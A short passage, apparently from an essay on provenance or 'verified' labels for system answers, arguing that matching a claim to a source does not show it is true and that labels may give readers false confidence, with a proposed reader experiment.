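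But the auditor's checks do not show that the insurer's rule is fair, or that people with low debts make fewer claims. They also do not protect against someone who publishes false information on a page they control, because a quotation from that page will match it perfectly. "Verified" can mean very little under Kadaboina's format, where an analogy recorded without a similarity score passes if the program can compute any score at all.

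A correct label on the first sentence would not show the patient that the leaflet is up to date, or that it has no further warning about kidney disease. The label could mislead him if he took "verified" to mean "true". Basu warns of this false sense of security, but none of these projects tested how labels affect readers. Labels might raise confidence without helping readers spot errors, as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answers with and without labels, including some false claims that the system had correctly traced to a mistaken source.
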